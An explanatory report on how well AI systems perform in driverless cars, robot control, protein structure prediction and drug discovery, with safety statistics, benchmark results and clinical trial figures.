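Far less can be fixed in advance on a public road, and the car industry underestimated the difficulty this causes. In December 2015 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said complete autonomy was about two years away. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing service by 2021, and General Motors planned a large driverless taxi service for 2019. In March 2018 Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, ordered up to 20,000 Jaguars that it said could provide a million trips a day.

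Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it provided about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, less than 1% of the promised number. It kept the task manageable by serving only areas that it had mapped in detail, and its cars can ask remote staff for advice. Waymo (2023) announced that by early 2023 its cars had covered a million miles without a driver, with two collisions serious enough to report to the police.

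Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company, expanded quickly in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, saying the company had misrepresented its safety information, and Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. This rare sequence of events, which hardly any test would have included, affected Cruise's future more than its average record did.

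Waymo had grown to 250,000 rides a week by April 2025. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to its safety data page. The last two columns below follow from the reductions Waymo reports on that page.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's total |
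|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 |

The reductions are 95%, 82% and 82%. Three serious crashes is a small number, but a count that low would be rare if the expected number were above nine, so a reduction of at least 85% is likely if the human figure is right.

The human figure covers all drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas, but not on motorways. It includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so the comparison is with existing traffic rather than with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, but it can't adjust for time of day, even though crashes are more common late at night. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow.

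Human drivers also fail to report many crashes, while Waymo must report even minor contact to the federal regulator. To allow for this, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would be 74% lower instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury figures have no such adjustment, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

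The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that the cars' crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68% below that of human drivers. It counted only crashes that the police would probably have recorded. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re did with the company. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, so the age of people's cars explains little of the gap.

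Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of their injury crashes. The figures don't show which vehicle hit the other or who was at fault.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. Its total has just about reached the 275 million miles that RAND estimated would be enough if nobody died, but any deaths would raise the number needed.

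### Robots that follow written instructions

OpenAI's hand, Swift and Waymo's cars each learned one job. A household robot would have to handle objects and requests it had not been prepared for, and collecting demonstrations of all of them was too expensive. In *RT-2* (2023), Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to get the missing knowledge from the web. They took a large model trained on images and text and continued training it on both web data and recorded robot movements.

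The model outputs movements as text. At each step it produces eight whole numbers. One signals whether to end the task, three move the arm, three rotate it and one sets the gripper. Each movement number has 256 possible values, so if the arm could move up to 10 centimetres either way in one step, neighbouring values would be about 0.8 millimetres apart. Because a movement is a short string of tokens, the model learns to produce it in the same way as it learns to answer a question about a photograph.

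The team compared two versions of RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier robot model without the web training. The ranges give the results on easier and harder cases.

| Task | RT-1 | RT-2 built on PaLI-X | RT-2 built on PaLM-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from training | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| New objects | 31–43% | 62–70% | 76–84% |
| New backgrounds | 9–71% | 48–96% | 71–75% |
| New surroundings | 14–26% | 35–63% | 33–36% |
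| Average on new conditions | 32% | 62% | 62% |

RT-2's web training made no difference on familiar tasks but about doubled its success on new ones. The robot could also pick up a toy dinosaur when asked for an extinct animal. It learned no new movements from the web and could only apply the ones in its robot data to more things. Its scores also fell in unfamiliar surroundings, as those of image classifiers do, and a robot that misreads a scene can fail to grasp an object.

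Later models needed less new data for each robot. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that tasks demonstrated only on a two-armed table robot also worked on Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo. Robots also inserted a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, after people had guided them through the tasks hundreds of times. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he had thought both tasks would require a sense of touch.

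Dexterity remained uneven. Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It picked things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time.

### A factory pilot

Google DeepMind announced the next version in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026). Its best-known result comes from active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where Apollo robots took metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model kept track of the work while another controlled the arms and hands.

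The robots succeeded 96% of the time. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that Google did not publish the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. If it is a single bracket, a robot would fill a container of ten without an error only 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66% of the time, and a person would have to find and fix the errors in the others. Factories were a sensible place to start because the parts, the bins and the order of work are known beforehand.

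### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models began to compete with specialised robot models in the same autumn. In tests by the robotics company XDOF on real two-armed robots, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of its attempts at 16 tasks, with 30 attempts per task. GPT-6 Astra had completed 19.6% two months earlier, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no system had done in 143 earlier attempts.

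Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds a similar jump across five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks on which the best system succeeded at least 80% of the time rose from a quarter in August to 43% in November, after growing by only eight percentage points over the whole previous year. Most tasks on real robots were still unsolved, and the robots were slow.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models only in simulation. Each model controlled a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, in ten household and industrial tasks. It practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

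GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at three tasks (playing a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart) and in 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no robot finished with any laundry in the washing machine. These models have not yet repeated the ten tasks on a physical G1, and OpenAI's block-turning results show that scores can drop sharply between simulation and a real robot.

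## Predicting the structures of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. The order of the amino acids is easy to read from the gene, but measuring the shape can take months or years of laboratory work. By 2021 experimenters had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, while billions of protein sequences were known.

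In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins from their sequences well enough for many biologists to call the problem solved. They had been working on it for half a century. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. The evidence was unusually strong because the predictions came before the experimental structures were published. But it covered single protein chains with one stable shape, and later tests have found the method much weaker outside that group.

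### A blind contest

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but some of them may have "predicted" shapes they already knew, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). To rule this out, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started a contest in 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP).

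CASP runs every two years. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have not yet published or, in some cases, finished measuring. Research groups submit predictions, usually within three weeks, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures without knowing which group made which prediction. The organisers choose hard cases, so a newly measured protein picked at random is on average easier to predict than a CASP target, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* points out.

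The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and finds how far each amino acid, or residue, is from its true position. The distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-millionths of a millimetre. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The score is the average of four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 Å of their true position, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å. Suppose the errors in a chain of five residues are 0.6, 1.5, 3.2, 6 and 11 Å. One residue is within 1 Å, two are within 2 Å, three within 4 Å and four within 8 Å, so the GDT is (20 + 40 + 60 + 80)/4 = 50.

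If the last residue were 40 Å away instead of 11, the GDT would still be 50. Another common measure, the root-mean-square deviation, would rise from 5.8 to 18.2 Å, because it is the square root of the average squared error. GDT therefore gives credit to a prediction that is mostly right but has one badly misplaced end.

Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 contest, offer a rough guide to GDT scores. A score of about 20 is close to random, and at 50 the overall arrangement of the chain is right. Above 80, more and more of the details are right, and above 95 a prediction is as accurate as a model built from measurements. On the hardest targets, the scores of the best predictions rose from around 40 to over 60 in 2018, when the first version of AlphaFold won.

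### How AlphaFold 2 works

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that starts from a protein's evolutionary history. A search program finds related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences. Related proteins usually keep the same shape even when many of their amino acids have changed, so the pattern of changes contains clues to the shape.

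Suppose that in 100 related proteins, position 12 is positively charged in half and negatively charged in the other half, and the same is true of position 57. If the two positions changed independently, about 50 proteins would have the same charge at both. If only three do, a change at one position has nearly always come with a compensating change at the other. A likely reason is that the two residues touch in the folded protein, where opposite charges attract and like charges repel. Two positions can also change together without touching, for instance because both touch a third, so methods from about 2010 onwards considered all pairs at once.

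AlphaFold 2 keeps this information in two tables of vectors. The sequence table has a row for each related protein and a column for each position in the chain. The pair table has an entry for every pair of positions, which comes to describe where the two residues lie relative to each other. The tables pass through 48 blocks of layers, and each block moves information both ways between them. To update the pair table's entry for positions 12 and 57, for example, the network combines those two columns of the sequence table and sums the results over all the rows. It also uses the pair table to adjust the attention weights in the sequence table.

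The distances implied by the pair table must also be possible in three-dimensional space. If residues A and B are 5 Å apart, and B and C are 6 Å apart, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart, so an entry implying 20 Å would conflict with the other two. Each block therefore updates the entry for every pair using the other two sides of the triangles that pair belongs to. This design does not guarantee that the distances agree, but it helps the network learn to keep them consistent.

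Next, the structure module turns the tables into positions in space. It treats each residue as a small rigid triangle, starts all the triangles at the same point, and moves and rotates each one over several rounds. The triangles don't have to stay joined as a chain during these rounds, so every part of the protein can improve at the same time. At the end, a conventional physics program repairs any impossible bonds, but this doesn't make the structure more accurate.

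The network then takes its own output as an additional input and repeats the whole process, making four passes in all. Jumper and colleagues extracted an intermediate structure after each block and watched the shape develop. One bacterial transport protein was close to its final shape after a few blocks, while a small protein from the COVID-19 virus kept rearranging almost to the end.

The developers trained the network on structures published by April 2018. As in BERT, they also trained it to fill in amino acids they had hidden in the related sequences. They then used a trained version to predict about 350,000 unknown structures, kept the most confident predictions and trained a new network on these and the measured structures. This made the final system considerably more accurate.

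AlphaFold 2 gives every residue in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the distances from that residue to its neighbours match the real ones. Over 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the average confidence of a prediction had a correlation of 0.76 with its actual accuracy, and chains with a confidence of 90 had an actual accuracy of about 89 on average.

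### The 2020 result

AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4 in the 2020 contest. The gap to the next best of the 146 entries was enormous.

| | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Median backbone error | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error over all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| GDT on the hardest targets | usually above 80 | below 60 |

The errors in ångströms cover 87 domains, which are parts of proteins that fold as units, and leave out the worst-fitting 5% of residues. The median GDT of 92.4 is a little below 95, the level that Lupas and colleagues consider equivalent to experimental measurement. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that nearly two-thirds of predictions were comparable to experimental structures.

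The scores were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, wondered aloud whether the anonymous group had cheated. Lupas's team had a test that nobody could have prepared for. For almost ten years it had held X-ray data on a microbe's membrane protein but could not work out the structure, which requires a good approximate model to start from. With AlphaFold 2's model, which scored about 80, the team solved the structure readily. The next best models scored about 55 and had too many local errors to be good starting points.

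AlphaFold 2 also did well on a much larger test of 3,144 chains published after its training data ended, none with a close relative among the training structures. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å, again excluding the worst 5% of residues. However, the system depends heavily on related sequences. Its accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 of them, though increasing their number beyond 100 helps little. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large sequence collections from the search, the average GDT on the contest targets fell by 6.1 points, mostly because the predictions for a few proteins got much worse.

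A typical prediction takes about a minute on one GPU once the search is done, so DeepMind could run the system on almost every known protein. Its public database began with 300,000 structures in 2021 and now has more than 214 million (Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Lee, 2026, *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*). A far larger open collection from another system, ESMFold2, was reported in May 2026 (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*).

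### Predictions against measured structures

Moult said at the end of the 2020 contest that the problem was solved for single protein chains. Lupas and colleagues largely agreed, provided the program has access to the sequence and structure databases and the protein has a stable fold. They also pointed out that a sequence determines much more than one static shape, including how the chain folds, how it moves and what it binds.

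Experimenters wanted to know whether they could use a prediction in place of a measurement. X-ray experiments produce a map of where a protein's electrons are, and researchers fit a model of the atoms to it. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared 102 predictions with such maps. They computed the maps without using the published models, starting instead from AlphaFold's predictions, so any bias would have favoured AlphaFold.

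The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the published models. Bending the predictions smoothly towards the published models raised their correlation to 0.67, so overall distortion explains less than half of the gap.

A protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals, so some disagreement between a prediction and a measured structure is normal. To measure this variation, the team compared 926 pairs of structures of the same protein in two crystal forms. The median difference within a pair was 0.6 Å, compared with 1.0 Å between AlphaFold's predictions and the measured structures. The side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out and often carry out the protein's chemistry, showed a similar pattern. About 20% of the predicted side chains differed substantially from the published model and at least 7% clearly contradicted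 the experimental data, compared with 6% and 2% between crystal forms.

AlphaFold's confidence scores gave a useful warning of these errors, but not a complete one.

| Confidence of the residue | Median error | Share more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

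The two rows for confidence below 80 are based on few residues, since 86% of those in the sample had a confidence above 90. An error of 1 Å matters little to a biologist comparing distantly related proteins, but it can mislead a chemist who wants to know which atoms of a drug touch the protein. Of the 733 residues important enough for the original publications to single out for discussion, 7% had predicted side chains that contradicted the experimental data, the same share as overall.

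Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating a prediction as a very good hypothesis. Experimenters already use predictions this way, as starting points for interpreting X-ray data. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which a prediction worked after every starting model from a measured protein structure had failed.

### Disorder and changing folds

In the 2021 predictions for human proteins, only 36% of residues had a confidence above 90, and 42% were below 70. For the bacterium *E. coli*, 73% were above 90. Much of the difference probably comes from disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, at least until they bind to something. Experiments often can't show a structure for these regions either. Low confidence is appropriate there, and the exact predicted coordinates mean little.

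A good prediction for a flexible stretch of protein describes the whole range of shapes it takes and how common each one is. The 2024 CASP contest tested this on a six-residue link between two parts of a bacterial protein. Groups could submit up to 1,000 shapes with a frequency for each. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of laboratory data (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*).

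Other proteins have two stable folds and switch between them. In the bacterial protein RfaH, for example, one part changes from a bundle of spirals into a rolled-up sheet when the protein binds to the machinery that copies genes. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (Chakravarty, Lee and Porter, 2024) reviews tests of several AlphaFold versions on such proteins, covering about 300,000 predicted structures. Even for proteins whose two folds were probably both in the training data, the programs found both in only 35% of cases. When two methods designed to produce more varied shapes were tested, between 30% and 49% of their predictions matched neither measured fold.

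A fold missing from the training data can be even harder to predict. The human protein BCCIP has two versions that share about 80% of their sequence but have completely different shapes. AlphaFold 2 and 3 both predict the common version correctly but give the other version the same shape. Experimenters published the second shape in 2023, after the training data cutoffs of both systems.

Chakravarty and colleagues think that AlphaFold matches sequences to structures it has memorised. The protein RfaH provides some evidence for this. Sequences related to RfaH's strongly suggest the sheet form, but AlphaFold 2, which had probably trained on the spiral form, predicts spirals. A similar network that had not trained on the spiral form predicts the sheet. Other researchers believe AlphaFold has learned something like the energy of a fold, which would let it judge unfamiliar shapes. Smaller changes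 in shape are easier to predict. By giving AlphaFold 2 only a sample of the related sequences, one group recovered different states of an enzyme and a signalling protein with more than 80% accuracy.

### Sequences altered beyond sense

If AlphaFold had learned the physics of folding, severely disrupting a protein's sequence should also disrupt the predicted structure. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, using 200 proteins published after the cutoff for the training data of AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2. They replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids, choosing replacements to do as much damage as possible, such as a large water-loving amino acid in place of a small water-repelling one. Most of the changes were near the middle of the sequence, which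 more often lies in the protein's core.

They compared each new prediction with AlphaFold 3's prediction for the original sequence, using a similarity score from 0 to 1 on which anything above 0.5 counts as the same fold. With 40% of the amino acids replaced, the average single chain still had the same predicted fold, as did more than 40% of the complexes of several chains. The single chains lost their predicted fold only when 70% were replaced. Deleting a tenth of the amino acids also left the predicted fold of most single chains intact. These results were the same whether or not the original protein resembled anything in the training data.

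The confidence scores also fell slowly as more amino acids were replaced. AlphaFold 3's overall score averaged 0.73 with 5% of the amino acids replaced and 0.62 with 20%, still above the 0.6 that users commonly take as a sign of a good prediction. The team also tested AlphaFold 3 on 15 proteins that switch folds, placing the changes where experiments had shown that they cause the switch, and its predictions rarely changed.

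Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so their true shapes are unknown. Some may have kept their fold, since natural relatives can share a shape even when well over half of their amino acids differ. But those relatives have passed through natural selection, which removes changes that break a protein. The changes here were meant to break the proteins, so it is very unlikely that most of the 200 kept their fold.

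One simple explanation is the training data. Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold 2 as producing the structure most likely to appear in the public archive of measured proteins, almost all of which are stable. A network that has never trained on chains that fail to fold has not learned to predict that failure, so its output is closer to the shape a sequence would have if it folded at all. Related sequences may also pull the prediction back to the family's usual shape. ESMFold, an earlier relative of ESMFold2 that works from a single sequence, lost the original fold much sooner, mostly when between 20% and 40% of the sequence had been changed, although it is less accurate on ordinary proteins.

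These results matter most to people who study mutations. An inherited disease often comes from a single changed amino acid, and if AlphaFold predicts the same structure with and without the change, that is no evidence that the change is harmless. The results also matter to engineers who design new proteins by adjusting a sequence until AlphaFold's output looks right.

Feldman and colleagues also report that AlphaFold often fails to rank its most accurate prediction first, though this usually makes little difference. AlphaFold normally produces five candidate structures and ranks them by confidence. On 100 proteins, AlphaFold 3 ranked the most accurate candidate first only about 25% of the time, and AlphaFold 2 did so at most 35% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the five are usually so alike that a wrong choice lowered accuracy by an average of 0.01 to 0.02 on the similarity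 scale. The largest loss was 0.17.

### Complexes of several molecules

Most proteins work by binding to other molecules, but AlphaFold 2 originally predicted the shape of a single chain. DeepMind soon adapted it to several chains. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system that also handles DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 relies less on the table of related sequences and more on the pair table. It replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, the type of model used in most image generators, applied to the positions of atoms. Because it places individual atoms instead of amino-acid triangles, it can use the same procedure for any kind of molecule.

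The 2024 CASP contest tested the new system soon after its release. Little room for improvement remained on single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the entrants did not miss the overall fold of any target. Nearly all predictions scoring below 90 were for proteins of more than 500 residues.

Complexes of several proteins were harder to predict. On 40 of them, the best entries typically scored about 0.8 out of 1 for predicting which residues touch across the boundary between proteins. Even the leading groups reached high accuracy on only slightly more than half of the targets, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

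Complexes of antibodies and their targets were the hardest protein structures to predict. An antibody and its target have not evolved together over long periods, so related sequences contain no matching changes that show where the two touch. The most successful group combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based program and still did poorly on three of eight such complexes. For RNA, deep learning was no better than traditional methods, and both did very badly without a similar known structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is lack of data, since the public archive released only 116 structures containing RNA alone in 2024.

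AlphaFold 3 gives a separate confidence score, ipTM, for how well the parts of a complex fit together. A value above 0.8 indicates a reliable prediction and one below 0.6 a probable failure. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing protein complexes in plant science*, tested it on a few plant proteins. A pair known to interact scored 0.63, and the score fell to 0.15 when they replaced one partner with a protein that should not bind. But another pair that laboratory experiments had shown to interact scored only 0.38 with the full sequences and 0.90 with just the parts that touch. A low score can therefore mean that the user entered too much of the protein's sequence.

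### Drug-like molecules

Drug designers want to know where a small molecule sits on a protein and how strongly it binds. Chakraborty and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 was 50% more accurate than the best traditional methods at placing molecules on proteins in PoseBusters, a standard test. AlphaFold 3 used only the protein's sequence and the molecule's chemical formula, whereas traditional programs usually start from a measured structure of the protein.

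For the 2024 contest, the drug companies Roche and Idorsia supplied 228 unpublished structures of molecules bound to four proteins. The organisers ran AlphaFold 3 themselves for comparison, and it clearly beat every competing group. Its median error was just over 1 Å, but some large failures raised the average to nearly 2 Å. Researchers often count anything under 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that a chemist deciding which compound to make next would accept that, and suggest 1 Å. About half of the predictions met that standard.

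All four proteins were well-known drug targets, and the archive already contained structures of them with other molecules attached, often with similar fragments. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate study in which such methods became much less accurate on new kinds of complex. Their own contest had only one target of a new kind, and one group placed the molecule correctly, which is too little evidence for a conclusion. A good score on familiar proteins is therefore a poor guide to how the method would do on a new one, where a prediction would be most valuable.

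Predictions of binding strength were much worse. The best predictions had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.42 with the measurements. If no values are tied, the method picks the stronger binder of two molecules (1 + 0.42)/2 = 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Giving the groups the measured structures did not help, so the predictions were not limited by errors in placing the molecules.

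### The 2026 contest

By 2026 CASP had largely stopped testing what AlphaFold does well. When it asked experimenters for new targets, it told them that a protein AlphaFold 3 can model well is probably not hard enough. According to CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* (2026), that round concentrated on antibodies, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, molecules with several shapes, and proteins that are very large, sit in membranes or have few known relatives. The round's average scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones, because a lower average might only mean that the targets were harder.

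The organisers presented the results in Rome from November 30. 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, write that EnsembleFold, a system built by a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, came first on single proteins, on complexes overall and on complexes with antibodies. EnsembleFold collects more evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs side by side and chooses among the candidate structures. The report gives rankings without scores, so readers can't tell from it how close the antibody predictions came to the measured structures, or how far the system was ahead of AlphaFold 3 alone.

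General-purpose AI agents have also started to try predicting protein structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), published on December 3, tested leading coding agents and found that they predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of known sequences and structures. Without the databases, their accuracy dropped sharply, and they were barely better than chance at choosing the best of several attempts at a protein.

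## Finding new drugs and materials

AlphaFold's developers could check its predictions against protein shapes that experimenters had already measured or would soon measure. A chemist who wants a new antibiotic or battery material has no such answer to check against. Someone has to propose candidates, rank them, make the best ones, test them in the laboratory, and show that they work in patients or products. With deep learning, proposing and ranking candidates takes very little effort, but the other stages still take months or years. About 90% of drug candidates that enter human trials never win approval, according to Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*. Reports between 2020 and 2023 often used "discovery" for results at very different stages.

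### Halicin

In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested 2,335 compounds, most of them approved drugs, on the bacterium *E. coli*. Of these, 120 cut the bacterium's growth by at least 80%. The team then trained a network to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would do the same.

The network treats a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. It starts with a list of numbers describing each bond and the atoms it joins. In each round, it updates every bond's list using the lists of neighbouring bonds, so after a few rounds each list describes a larger piece of the molecule. The network then combines the lists into one vector, which it converts to a probability. On compounds held out of training, it had an AUC of 0.896.

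The team used the network to rank 6,111 compounds that researchers had studied as treatments for human diseases. It tested the 99 highest-ranked compounds that were not in the training data, and 51 stopped *E. coli* from growing. Only two of the 63 lowest-ranked compounds did. The team then searched the 51 for a compound with low predicted toxicity that did not resemble the training compounds. It found one that other researchers had investigated for diabetes and renamed it halicin.

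The team later retrained the network on the new results, and it scored 107 million molecules from an online catalogue in four days. They picked 23 that had high scores and were unlike any known antibiotic.

| Step | Library of studied drugs | Online catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds ranked | 6,111 | 107,349,233 |
| Compounds tested on bacteria | 99 | 23 |
| Active compounds | 51 | 8 |
| Compounds tested in mice | 1 | 0 |

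The team gave halicin to mice with two kinds of infection. Six had wounds infected with a strain of the hospital bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists the usual antibiotics. After a day of treatment with a halicin cream, five of them had too few bacteria to detect, while untreated mice had about 100 million per gram of tissue. Halicin also cleared a gut infection in all four mice that received it, faster than metronidazole, a standard drug. These effects were strong, but the groups were very small.

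The ranking was clearly informative, but only for molecules fairly similar to the training compounds. In a third library, of 9,997 compounds from a tuberculosis project, no compound scored above 0.37, while the top score among the studied drugs was 0.97. The team tested 300 compounds from this library and none was active. The low scores were accurate, but the network could not find anything useful there.

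Stokes and colleagues also compared their network with five other models and presented halicin's rank as evidence for deep learning. Their network ranked it 89th, and four of the others ranked it between 273rd and 1,987th. But the researchers chose halicin because their network had ranked it highly, so the comparison favours that network. A fair comparison would have tested each model's top 99 molecules in the laboratory.

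Halicin has not advanced far beyond testing in mice. In 2024, researchers were still testing it in infected worms (*In Vivo Effect of Halicin on Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus-Infected Caenorhabditis elegans*).

### Later antibiotics

The halicin network's scores came without reasons, so they were little help to a chemist trying to improve a molecule. In December 2023 Felix Wong and colleagues, some of whom had worked on halicin, addressed this problem in a search published in *Nature*. They measured the effects of 39,312 compounds on human cells and on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and blood infections. Networks trained on those results scored about 12 million compounds for antibiotic activity and harm to human cells.

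For each promising compound, a tree search like the ones in Go programs removed atoms and bonds to find a small piece that still scored highly on its own. Compounds that share such a piece form a possible new class of antibiotic. The team tested 283 compounds, and one class killed drug-resistant *S. aureus* and reduced skin and thigh infections in mice. These pieces show what the network responds to, which may differ from the chemical cause of the effect, but they let the team choose whole families of compounds instead of single ones.

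In 2025 a group that again included James Collins, a senior author on both earlier studies, had networks design new molecules instead of searching catalogues. The team made 24 of the more than 36 million designs. Seven worked against bacteria, and two of those treated infections in mice. Few designs reach the laboratory because a chemist has to work out how to make each one.

### A drug for scarred lungs

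Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone much further. The disease scars the lungs and typically kills within a few years of diagnosis. One of Insilico's programs ranked human proteins by combining data from scarred tissue with published papers and patents, and identified TNIK, an enzyme that drug companies had largely ignored in this disease. Another program generated molecules to block it. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that reaching a drug candidate took about 18 months, and that 78 healthy volunteers then took part in a first safety trial.

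The first controlled trial in patients, published in June 2025, lasted 12 weeks and had 71 participants. Seventeen received a placebo, and three groups of 18 received different doses. The trial mainly tested safety, but researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. The figures below come from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025).

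| | 60 mg once a day | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in lung capacity | +98.4 ml | −20.3 ml |
| 95% interval | +10.9 to +185.9 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 ml |
| Patients with serious adverse events | 7 of 18 | 3 of 17 |

The two groups differed by about 119 ml. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a margin of about 130 ml either way, so chance could still explain the difference. The trial compared three doses, and the headline figure comes from the dose with the best result. Serious adverse events were more common at that dose, though the numbers are too small to show that the drug caused them. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

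Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in July that it was starting a larger trial, which should settle whether the drug works. The 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks.

### Success rates by trial phase

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published a first count of how drugs from companies founded to use AI fare in clinical trials. *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* summarises their results up to December 2023.

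| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can people take it safely? | Does it help patients? |
| AI-discovered drugs that finished | 24 | 10 |
| Succeeded | 21 (88%) | 4 (40%) |
| Usual success rate | 40–65% | 30–40% |

Jayatunga and colleagues combined these rates with the usual success rate for phase III, the large final trials, and concluded that the chance of passing all three phases might double. Nearly all of the gain comes from phase I. At the rates in the table, 35 of 100 candidates would pass the first two phases, compared with about 18 if 50% passed phase I and 35% of those passed phase II.

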